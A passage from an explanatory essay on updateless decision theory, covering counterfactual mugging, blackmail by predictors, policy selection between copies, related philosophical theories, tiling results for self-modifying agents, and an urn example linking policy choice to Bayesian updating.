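Under the prior, paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, but once the agent has seen tails, paying leaves her $100 worse off. She can't improve her policy for one outcome while ignoring the other, as the commuter could with the forecasts in the umbrella case, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

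### Why followers of CDT, EDT and TDT refuse

A causal decision theorist who has seen tails notes that handing over the money causes her to lose $100 and causes nothing good.

An evidential decision theorist who paid would learn that Omega had predicted she would pay. In Newcomb's problem, a favourable prediction meant that the box held a million dollars. Here it earns money only on heads, and she already knows the coin landed tails, so she compares −100 with 0 and refuses.

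A follower of TDT gets one step further, because supposing that she returns "pay" changes Omega's prediction. But the coin stays tails under every intervention, so the prize is zero whichever output she supposes.

Yudkowsky conceded this in July 2009, using a version with a $1,000 payment and a $1,000,000 prize. He thought the agent obviously had to pay, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he had no general theory that produced that answer, and no formal way to say that he wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed. In a forum thread of November 2010, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one participant replied that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical. The thread also records a consensus that the case was a pretty good argument for preferring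 UDT to TDT.

An agent has to change two things at once to get the answer Yudkowsky wanted. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), anyone who wants to act as she would ideally have committed herself to act must evaluate her decision rule instead of her single act, and must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. The arithmetic of the mugging shows why one change without the other is useless. Let q be the chance that Omega expects her to pay, which she holds fixed if she considers only her physical act. Each cell gives the value of paying and then the value of refusing:

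| | Conditioning on tails | Using the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Varying only the act | −100 and 0 | 5,000q − 50 and 5,000q |
| Varying the decision rule | −100 and 0 | 4,950 and 0 |

CDT is in the top left and TDT in the bottom left. A causal decision theorist who merely forgot how the coin had landed would move to the top right, where paying still loses her $50 on average. Only the combination in the bottom right, which Dai's theory and FDT share, favours paying.

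### How UDT 1.0 works

Dai's agent is the program S, which receives an input X and returns an output Y. He builds two further things into S. One is a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, each of which describes a whole world that the agent cares about. The other is a utility function over the ways these programs might run. When X arrives, the agent does the following:

1. She searches the world-programs for places where something calls S with the input X, or runs an equivalent routine.
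2. For each output Y, she uses her "mathematical intuition" to estimate how all the world-programs would run if S returned Y on X.
3. She multiplies the utility of each combination of histories by its estimated probability, and adds up the results.
4. She returns the Y with the highest total.

In symbols, she maximizes the sum, over all combinations of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, of

P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

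Here P_Y is her mathematical intuition's estimate for the output Y. If the value of what happens in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U is a sum of terms, one per world, each with a fixed weight, and these weights serve as the prior.

She needs two world-programs for the mugging, each with a weight of 0.5, and she starts with $100 in both. The tails world calls S with the input "tails". If S returns "pay", she ends with nothing, and otherwise she keeps her $100. In the heads world, Omega never asks her to pay, but his prediction routine computes what S returns on "tails". If the answer is "pay", she ends with $10,100, and otherwise with $100. Returning "pay" is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, and returning "refuse" is worth $100, so the difference is $4,950, as before.

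The agent performs this calculation after Omega has told her that the coin landed tails. She uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, the one for "tails", but she never sets the weight of the heads world to zero. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), the two universes have unchanging weights, and her decision has logical consequences in both.

She can still ignore a world if nothing in it depends on what S returns on X. Suppose she includes a third world in which Omega does not exist. It adds the same amount to the totals for "pay" and "refuse", so it doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight. In everyday life most of the worlds that her evidence rules out are like this, which is why an updateless agent usually behaves as if she had updated.

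Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor either. Let m be the amount by which returning "pay" raises the chance that he predicts payment. On average, paying gains her 0.5 × 10,000 × m and costs her 0.5 × 100, so she should pay whenever m is above 0.01. Only one input requires a decision here, so Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, gives the same answer.

### Blackmail that depends on the answer

Paying Omega strikes many people as foolish. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, *counterfactual blackmail*, in which the updateful agent looks foolish instead. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the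 agent will stop it. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so an agent that follows CDT pays. The researcher can see from the code that it will pay, so he releases the virus. An agent that chooses among policies compares "pay if blackmailed", which loses $100 million, with "refuse if blackmailed", which loses nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus.

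This case is easier to accept than the mugging because the agent never loses anything by following the best policy. It is also weaker evidence against updating because the release of the virus, unlike the coin toss, depends on the agent's output. A follower of TDT can therefore suppose that the release did not happen, as she could with the hitchhiker's rescue.

The two cases become more alike when the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. An agent who would pay always loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. Refusing is $100 better under the prior, so a follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is giving up $1,000,000 to save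 $1,000. If he made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, she would pay.

### Binding oneself, being resolute and being updateless

A person who knew of Omega's game in advance could make sure that she paid. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she turns Omega down. The contract changes her incentives, so after tails even a causal decision theorist would pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Nesov excludes such contracts by having her learn of the game only after the toss.

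Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that philosophers talk about binding oneself in two senses. In one, an agent has extra options that take her directly to the outcome some plan would have produced. In the other, she has extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans.

This kind of willpower is close to what the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice* in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser updates her beliefs as usual but sticks to her earlier plan, even if she would now prefer something else were she starting afresh. McClennen contrasted her with a *sophisticated* chooser, who expects her later self to do whatever looks best at the time and plans around it. In the chapter "The feasibility of resolute choice", he argues that a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a modest fee for something she could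 do herself. Suppose Omega announces his game beforehand, and a broker offers, for $5, to hold $100 of the agent's money, give it to Omega on tails and return it on heads. A sophisticated chooser who doesn't trust herself to pay Omega accepts the offer and ends up with −$105 on tails or $9,995 on heads. A resolute chooser gets −$100 or $10,000, so she is $5 better off either way.

Resolute choice doesn't help in Nesov's case, though, because the agent had no plan to stick to. An updateless chooser needs neither a plan nor a contract. After the coin lands tails, she works out for the first time which policy the prior favours and acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an advantage of their theory, since its followers adopt the best predisposition on the spot. Like Soares and Fallenstein, they list among the forerunners of this idea the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994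 that people should make decisions by choosing among general policies.

Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some rely on its being rational not to reopen a settled question, so they don't apply to someone who never settled it. Others start from an evaluation of procedures for deliberating and conclude that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure even when it requires choosing against one's preferences. An argument of this second kind could justify paying Omega.

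Binding and updateless choice also differ when a prediction comes before the agent can bind itself. In *retro blackmail*, another case from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If it rewrote itself to refuse, he would foresee this and leave it alone. But a follower of CDT believes it cannot influence the copy. If it is convinced that the copy would not rewrite itself, it expects him to release the virus whatever it does, so it wants to remain able to pay. It would even give $49 million to avoid the modification. To solve this case, an agent that chooses among policies must also recognize that it and the copy are running the same computation.

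The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a middle course, in which readers commit now, permanently, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They would then act as followers of FDT do, but out of loyalty to their past selves, and would not have to claim that the act is rational by ordinary standards. The essay plays down the problem of earlier predictions, arguing that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for it to matter. That is plausible for human beings, but the essay gives someone who had not made the commitment before Omega arrived no reason to pay.

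A defender of CDT can also deny that losing money in these cases is a fault in the theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way in 2004 about cases like *Satan's Apple*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will lose 10 by being expelled from Eden. Taking each piece is better for her whatever she does with the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take some finite number and stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve is not irrational, and that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

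Meacham turns this into a general principle that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle, comparing it to an earlier defence that appealed to randomized acts, which he thinks is equally problematic. If the principle is correct, the mugging is not evidence against CDT, because a causal decision theorist who could bind herself before the toss would do so and gain $4,950 on average.

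### Paying for a world that isn't real

The main objection to paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails. She would receive the $10,000 only in a world that she knows is not the real one, so giving up $100 gains her nothing. Nesov strengthens this objection by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so that even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the coin lands the same way in practically every branch. The agent therefore can't justify paying by supposing that a version of her in another branch gets the $10,000.

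Defenders of paying usually argue first that people who pay do better. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I worked out that you would have refused." Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Both conversations were equally likely before the toss, so the commenter concludes that it is better to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, and that giving up $100 now does not raise the chance of receiving anything.

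Soares and Fallenstein claim more generally that agents who choose policies outperform agents who condition on their observations. An agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that imitates conditioning, but the reverse isn't true. Their claim is correct if we measure performance by the prior. But among people to whom Omega has said "tails", those who refuse to pay are always $100 better off than those who pay. Comparing success therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagree about which population to count.

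Writers on LessWrong later proposed a symmetrical version that avoids this difficulty. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 whatever happens, and one who would refuse in both gains nothing, so the payer is no longer worse off in the real world. But it is less clear that this version supports choosing without updating. An agent who has seen heads may well think that her choice is good evidence of what she would have done on tails, or even that the two are the same choice. Either belief gives her a reason to pay that uses only her posterior probabilities.

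Another reply is that a good theory of choice shouldn't need external commitment devices. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who knew of the game beforehand should commit herself to paying. If so, a causal decision theorist would spend money on contracts and brokers to make herself do what a follower of UDT does for free. This is a real disadvantage of CDT, but it arises only for offers that she can anticipate. A causal decision theorist who rewrites her decision procedure today will pay every future Omega whose coin has not yet landed, and she can consistently refuse the present one, whose coin already has.

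*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a less strange problem with the same structure as the mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer from her silence that a card is high, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. This better policy requires her to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card, for the sake of a high card that she knows she didn't draw. People often do the same when they refuse to answer some harmless questions so that they can also refuse awkward ones. However, most of them will be asked again, which gives them an ordinary reason to follow this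 policy that Nesov's agent lacks.

The force of the objection also depends on what the weights mean. If they are beliefs, giving heads a weight of 0.5 after seeing tails looks like ignoring evidence. A defender has to say that the agent is as sure as anyone that the coin landed tails, but uses different numbers to choose. If the weights measure how much she cares about each world, learning how the coin landed doesn't oblige her to care less about the heads world. But she isn't obliged to keep caring about it either, and an agent who cares only about worlds that might still be real seems consistent when she refuses to pay.

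### Which prior, and which facts

Nesov gives the probabilities for the coin but not the probability of meeting Omega, and whether an agent should pay depends on it. A commenter introduced a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent is about to meet one of them, No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should adopt the policy of paying only if p is below about 0.33.

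Other participants replied that the agent has in fact met Omega, so she can ignore No-mega. A critic correctly objected that an updateless agent has given up this kind of reasoning, since meeting Omega is an observation like any other. She can instead argue that her prior gives more weight to worlds where someone rewards paying than to worlds where someone punishes it. That may well be true, since the story describes a predictor who rewards paying and gives no hint of one who punishes it. But the usual claim that followers of UDT pay then applies only to those with a suitable prior. *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation she might be in.

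It is also unclear how much the agent should ignore. In a variant of the mugging, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks for $100 if the digit is even, and he would have paid $10,000 to a suitable agent if it had been odd. Before doing any arithmetic, the agent may regard odd and even as equally likely, and then paying looks as good as it did with the coin. But if her mathematical intuition calculates the digit while she is deciding, she will conclude that the world with the prize was never possible, and she will refuse. Under UDT 1.0, she ignores her observations when she weighs the worlds, but not what she has proved.

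This also causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. One of the open problems cousin_it listed in 2010 gives the agent much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason that the agent will simulate him, treat his prediction as settled and take both boxes, so he leaves box B empty and she gets only $1,000. Dai returned to the discussion in 2023 and wrote that the obvious remedy is to make the agent updateless about logical facts too, but that nobody yet knew how to do this without running into other problems.

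### Attitudes to risk

The value of $4,950 comes from counting each dollar as one unit of utility and averaging by probability. Agents with other attitudes to risk can choose by the prior and still disagree about whether to pay. Let Omega's prize be Z dollars instead of $10,000.

If utility is linear in money, paying is worth 0.5Z − 50, so the agent pays if Z is above $100. If she has $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she pays if 900 × (1,000 + Z) is more than 1,000², or Z is above about $111.

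The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for agents who are cautious in a different way. They start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by a function of its probability, instead of by the probability itself. If the function is the square, a chance of 0.5 counts as 0.25. Paying is then worth −100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100), which is positive only if Z is above $300.

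| Rule | Pays if the prize exceeds | With a prize of $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | $100 | Pays |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of $1,000 | $111 | Pays |
| Buchak's rule with the square function | $300 | Refuses |

With Nesov's prize of $10,000, an agent who follows Buchak's rule still values paying at $2,425. She would refuse only if we replaced the square with a power of about 6.7 or more, which would make her extremely cautious. Nesov's example is robust only because the prize is so large.

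An agent who follows Buchak's rule can also make plans that conflict with her later preferences when no predictor is involved. Suppose she gets $100 if a coin lands heads, and if it lands tails she chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. Before the toss, she values the plan of taking the $30 at 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. The plan of gambling gives her at least $45 with probability 0.9 and $100 with probability 0.5, so she values it at 0.81 × 45 + 0.25 × 55 = 50.2 and plans to gamble. After the coin lands tails, the gamble is worth only 0.64 × 45 = 28.8 to her, and she prefers the $30. A resolute chooser gambles because she planned to, and an updateless chooser gambles because that policy has the higher value under the prior. An agent who applies the rule afresh after the toss takes the $30.

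## Two copies paid to act differently: choosing the whole policy

In the puzzle that led Dai to revise UDT, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number, then picks option A or B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, Omega gives each of them $10. Otherwise they get nothing. The puzzle involves no coin and no reward in an unreal world.

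A copy can let its pick depend on its number, so there are four policies:

| Pick on seeing "1" | Pick on seeing "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

People don't find this hard. One reader of Dai's post matched the numbers and letters in their usual order, 1 with A and 2 with B, and trusted that a copy would do the same. Dai replied that he was asking whether an algorithm could find a good answer just by considering how its own outputs are connected, not whether someone could find one.

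### One output at a time

On seeing "1", a follower of UDT 1.0 compares what would happen if S returned A on "1" with what would happen if it returned B. The payoff also depends on what S returns on "2", which is a different computation, so her mathematical intuition has to tell her how the two are related. Dai considers two possibilities:

- *The outputs match.* If returning A on "1" implies A on "2", then by symmetry B implies B. Both options look worthless.
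- *The outputs differ.* If returning A on "1" implies B on "2", then by symmetry B implies A. Both options look worth $10, so she might as well return A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

She might instead treat the other copy's pick as independent of hers. If she thinks it will pick A with probability q, she values A at 10(1 − q) dollars and B at 10q dollars. Suppose both copies think A is the more natural letter and set q at 0.6. Both then pick B, expecting $6 on average, and get nothing because their letters match.

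UDT 1.0 can succeed with the right intuition. Suppose the copy that sees "1" is certain that the other will pick B whatever she does, and the copy that sees "2" is certain that the other will pick A. They then pick A and B, and both predictions come true. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post showed that only this intuition and its mirror image are certain, right about what will happen, and right about what would happen if one copy's output were different. Another participant objected that the problem gives an agent no grounds for certainty. That seems right, because an agent who knows only the rules has no reason to prefer this intuition to its mirror image. A designer who builds it in has therefore chosen the answer for the agent.

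UDT 1.0 can fail when one policy is clearly the best, as well as when two are equally good. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again after being told that this is its second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. Let g be its probability that the other press is green. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars and pressing red 5(1 − g), so a follower of UDT 1.0 presses green only if g is above 1/3. If it sets g at 0.2, red looks worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. If it does this both times, it gets $5 instead of $10.

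### Choosing the mapping first

In UDT 1.1, the agent first sets her input aside. She lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that she might be carrying out, works out how the world would go under each, and selects the best. She then looks up the output that mapping assigns to the input she received.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping f as the sum, over all combinations of histories E, of

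M(f, E) × U(E).

U(E) is the utility of those histories, as in the formula for UDT 1.0. M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to them. This probability now depends on a whole mapping instead of one output for one input. Once the agent has found the best mapping, f\*, she returns f\*(X) for whatever input X she receives. As McAllister notes, if she remembers f\*, she never needs to calculate expected utilities again.

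In Dai's case, each mapping determines both copies' picks, so the agent doesn't have to guess what the other copy will do. The expected utilities are the payoffs in the table above. But two mappings tie for best, and McAllister gives no rule for choosing between them. Suppose the copy that sees "1" selects "A on 1, B on 2", while the copy that sees "2" selects "B on 1, A on 2". Each then looks up its own entry, and both pick A. If each copy broke the tie at random, they would succeed half the time, no better than if each had tossed a coin to pick its letter.

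The copies therefore need a fixed way to break ties, such as taking the mapping that comes first alphabetically. Since they run the same code, they consider the mappings in the same order and both choose "A on 1, B on 2". Two differently written programs with the same aim couldn't rely on this. If Omega labelled them with a spade and a club instead of numbers, one program might put spades first and the other clubs.

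Differing preferences cause a further difficulty. Dai imagined two agents who are identical except for their preferences. Each picks C or D, and they get nothing if they pick the same letter. If they pick differently, the one who picks D gets 5 and the one who picks C gets 4. Each agent therefore ranks a different mapping as best. Dai saw no principled way to choose between the two good outcomes. He suspected that considering how agents' outputs are connected would never be enough to produce a fair result between agents with different aims, since it isn't always enough even for copies of a single agent.

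### What the agent is deciding about

Under UDT 1.0, an agent decides only for situations that share her input, such as those of an identical twin or a simulation. Under UDT 1.1, she decides for every input at once, so her decision also covers situations where she would see something different and should act differently.

Demski and colleagues point out that if nobody told the agent in the coloured-button problem which try it was on, both presses would depend on a single output, and UDT 1.0 would select green every time. Telling the agent "this is your second try" reveals nothing about the payoffs, but it splits one decision into two and can cost the agent $5. This information does no harm under UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy.

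An agent who made a plan before the copying would control what both copies do. Neither copy controls the other afterwards, but in UDT 1.1 each repeats the calculation the original agent would have made. The result doesn't depend on the number a copy sees, so the copy that has seen "1" arrives at the same plan for both as the copy that has seen "2".

Dai's case supports choosing whole policies, but it gives no independent support for ignoring evidence. Seeing "1" rules out no world, because both copies exist in the same one, whereas seeing tails in counterfactual mugging rules out the world that contains the prize. An agent in Dai's case could update her beliefs about the world as usual, compare the four mappings using her posterior, and still find the right policy. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can therefore accept that the copies should choose a whole policy.

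### Three neighbouring theories

Several philosophers have also proposed theories in which an agent evaluates something larger than a single act. Meacham's version is the closest to UDT 1.1. He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a function that assigns acts to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of an agent's credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. The *cohesive expected utility* of a strategy CS is the sum, over all worlds w, of

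ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

Here ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon marks the world's dependence on the strategy, which can be read causally or evidentially. The agent should do whatever a strategy with the highest total assigns to her present problem.

Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences a person had, and prefers the ones she ought to have with no evidence. Some ask why it is reasonable for her to act on these instead of her current credences. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the question assumes the standard theory.

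The two copies have different beliefs about their own numbers, so they face different decision problems, and a comprehensive strategy can assign A to one and B to the other. But Meacham only requires an act to belong to some best strategy. One best strategy assigns A to the first copy and B to the second, and another does the reverse, so both copies may pick A unless he adds a tie-breaking rule.

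Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, stays within causal decision theory. He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. By "decision" he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist offers a person $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make her ill for a few hours. She gets the money whether or not she drinks it. At noon she would have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't honestly form the intention. But a firm decision before midnight would cause both the scientist's reading of her intention and the drinking, and judged as a whole, that decision is worth making.

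Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction. He calls a diagram that includes such decisions *reflexive*. To evaluate an act, he removes the decision from the diagram and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow represents their common cause and doesn't mean that the act affects the past. The agent evaluates her acts using the beliefs she has when she first decides. On this account, she must have been committed to taking one box before she had ever thought about the matter, which Spohn admits may be a weakness.

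He also considers rules that make acts depend on earlier events, but warns that the agent may not be able to follow the best one. The quickest way to find lost glasses is to look in the office if they are there and in the fridge if they are there, but someone who doesn't know where they are can't do this. People can make their acts depend only on what they will have learned by the time they act. Each copy sees its number, so the copies can follow "A on 1, B on 2". But Spohn has no definite answer for the two copies, because he leaves open the general rule for agents with more than one decision to make and thinks nobody knows it.

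In Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory*, the agent intervenes on her policy instead of her act. Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as source code written on a napkin. The agent uses her current credences, except that she doesn't condition on anything she observed after her policy came into existence. She therefore pays Omega in counterfactual mugging.

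This date affects how she should treat her twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the board is both agents' policy, so each should cooperate. If the professor only writes "design an agent" and the students happen to choose the same algorithm, the agents have separate policies that don't causally influence each other. Each should then treat the other's act as fixed and defect. Followers of FDT would cooperate in both cases.

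Barnett counts two policies as the same if they agree about the agent's present problem. A gym example motivates this restriction. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a customer, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did, and gives probability p to having done so. Her expected gain from signing up is 100p − 50 dollars, so she should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. If she compared policies covering both years, the best would be to preregister and then sign up. She would then sign up even if she had almost certainly forgotten to preregister.

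The same restriction causes trouble for the two copies. If seeing "1" and seeing "2" count as different problems, the first copy compares only "be an agent who picks A on 1" with "be an agent who picks B on 1". Neither option determines the choice on "2", so she has to guess it, as a follower of UDT 1.0 does.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Probabilities she uses | The two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
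| UDT 1.0 | One output for one input | The prior | May fail |
| UDT 1.1 | A whole mapping | The prior | Succeed with a shared tie-breaking rule |
| Cohesive expected utility | A strategy for every decision problem | Initial credences | Succeed with a shared tie-breaking rule |
| Reflexive causal theory | An act, with the decision as its cause | Beliefs at the first decision | No definite answer |
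| Policy-based causal theory | What her policy does in the present problem | Current credences, without observations made after the policy arose | May fail |

### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Meacham sees it as an advantage of his theory that it recommends itself in cases where CDT and EDT recommend being a different kind of agent. Demski and colleagues study a similar property, which they call *tiling*. A feature of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it. They want to know when safety features would survive in an AI system that could modify itself, and they prove three results for updateless agents.

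In their model, some acts are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Any policy that contains self-modifications has an equivalent without them, which includes the forced responses from the start and replaces each self-modification with an act that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that such equivalent policies have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the environment could otherwise reward agents just for modifying themselves. In the comments on the forum essay *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, Demski calls a related assumption a big one, but the sort he would expect to need to justify UDT.

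Under Policy Fairness, a follower of UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because an equivalent policy without it is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation. With two options for each of 100 possible observations, that calculation covers about 10³⁰ policies. A realistic agent has to leave some thinking for later, so it must trust choices it cannot yet predict.

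A follower of UDT 1.0 leaves her other choices for later, but the result for her requires a second assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as her actual policy, then each of its acts, considered separately, must look at least as good as her actual act.

Dai's case shows what this assumption excludes. Suppose the copy that sees "1" has a third option, which is to pick A and rewrite the shared procedure so that it returns B on "2". This guarantees $10. If she thinks the other copy is equally likely to pick either letter, simply picking A is worth $5, so she prefers to rewrite the procedure. Yet the ordinary policy "A on 1, B on 2" produces the same picks and is also worth $10. Its act on "1" looks worse than rewriting only when she evaluates that act separately. A follower of UDT 1.1 does not need the third option, because she can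 choose the ordinary policy directly.

An agent can also be content with her procedure and still fail. If the first copy were wrongly certain that the other would always pick the opposite letter, she would expect to get $10 by picking A. She would see no reason to rewrite her procedure, and both copies might end up with nothing.

Demski and colleagues think Policy Coordination comes too close to assuming that the agent trusts her own decisions. Their third result, also for UDT 1.0, replaces both assumptions with five others:

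- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A self-modification has the same expected utility as its harmless look-alike would have if the agent's policy already included the forced response.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Take any two observations and the best pair of responses to them. If the agent supposes only that her second response is "the one from the best pair", without knowing which act that is, she expects her best first response to do at least as well as the best pair.
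- *Action Coordination.* She is certain that the response that looks best for one observation by itself is also the one from the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* She is certain that she will choose, for each observation, whatever maximizes expected utility by the UDT 1.0 rule.

The proof compares a self-modification with the agent's best ordinary act. The two assumptions about self-modification imply that rewriting herself is worth no more than the best pair of responses. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that she can get that much with an ordinary act if her other response is the one from the best pair. Given Action Coordination, the same holds if her other response is the one that looks best by itself. She will choose that response by the last assumption, so her best ordinary act is worth at least as much as rewriting herself.

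The step that uses Action Coordination fails in the coloured-button case. The best pair is green and green, but when g is 0.2, red looks better for each press considered separately. The agent's best ordinary act is worth $4, while pressing green and forcing the other press to be green is worth $10, so the agent would pay up to $6 to rewrite itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* summarizes the conditions of this theorem as a coherent prior and logical omniscience (knowing everything that follows from what one knows). Omniscience isn't one of the five assumptions, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires something close to it. The agent must be able to judge how good the best response will be before she knows what it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and regard the requirement as a weakness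 of their proof.

The later work allows the agent to underestimate the value of the best pair by some amount ε, and shows that she then never prefers self-modification by more than ε. The average error shrinks towards zero under certain conditions on how she learns. But unless she must keep exploring, the proof still depends on an assumption about how her responses to different observations fit together.

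## Balls from an urn: when choosing a policy reproduces Bayesian updating

An agent who never conditions on what she sees can still learn from it, as Dai showed with an example when he first presented UDT. He borrowed the example's urn from Yudkowsky. It holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent knows which colours have already come out and announces a probability that the next ball is red.

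Dai scores each forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A forecast of 1/2 scores −1 whichever colour is drawn. Giving the drawn colour a probability of 1/4 scores −2, and giving it 1 scores 0. The agent wants to maximise its total score over the ten draws, averaged over every order in which the balls might be drawn.

### Forecasts without updating

If we keep track only of colours, there are 252 possible orders, all equally likely. A policy assigns a forecast to every list of colours the agent might have seen so far. Take the entry for the list that contains a single red ball. Of the 252 orders, 126 begin with red. In 56 of these the second ball is also red, and in 70 it is white. If the entry is r, it adds to the total score over all orders

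56 × log r + 70 × log(1 − r).

This is highest when r = 56/126, or 4/9. The 126 orders that begin with white don't affect the best r, because the agent never uses this entry in those orders. The same calculation gives 1/2 for the first draw, and for every other entry it gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. If the first seven balls are red, red, white, white, red, red and red, an agent following the best policy announces 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, and then 0 for the last three draws.

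A Bayesian makes exactly these forecasts by conditionalizing. The updateless agent makes them without ruling out any order or changing any order's weight. Dai points out that the agent could even approximate them by generating random functions from lists of colours to forecasts, working out the average score of each, and keeping the best. The best policy scores about −7.98 whatever the order, while always announcing 1/2 scores −10.

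The forecasts also depend on the prior, which this method takes as given. Other assumptions about how someone filled the urn lead to other forecasts:

| How the urn was filled | Best forecast after one red ball |
|---|---|
| With five red and five white balls | 4/9 |
| By tossing a fair coin for the colour of each ball | 1/2 |
| With a number of red balls from 0 to 10, all equally likely | 2/3 |

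The match with Bayesian updating also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the agent earned the probability she had given to the colour drawn. The entry after one red ball would then add 56r + 70(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0, so the best policy would announce 0. A Bayesian with the same incentive would also announce 0, although she believes the probability is 4/9. The two methods therefore agree about the best act. In Dai's example, that act is to announce the posterior, because the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts.

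### Why the two methods agree

The agreement holds far beyond urns. Write P(w) for the prior probability of a world w, π(E) for the act that a policy π assigns to the observation E, and U(a, w) for the utility of act a in world w. The value of the policy is the sum, over all worlds w, of

P(w) × U(π(E), w),

where E is whatever the agent observes in w. In those worlds P(w) equals P(E) × P(w | E). If we group the worlds by observation, the policy's value becomes the sum, over all observations E, of

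P(E) × EU(π(E) | E),

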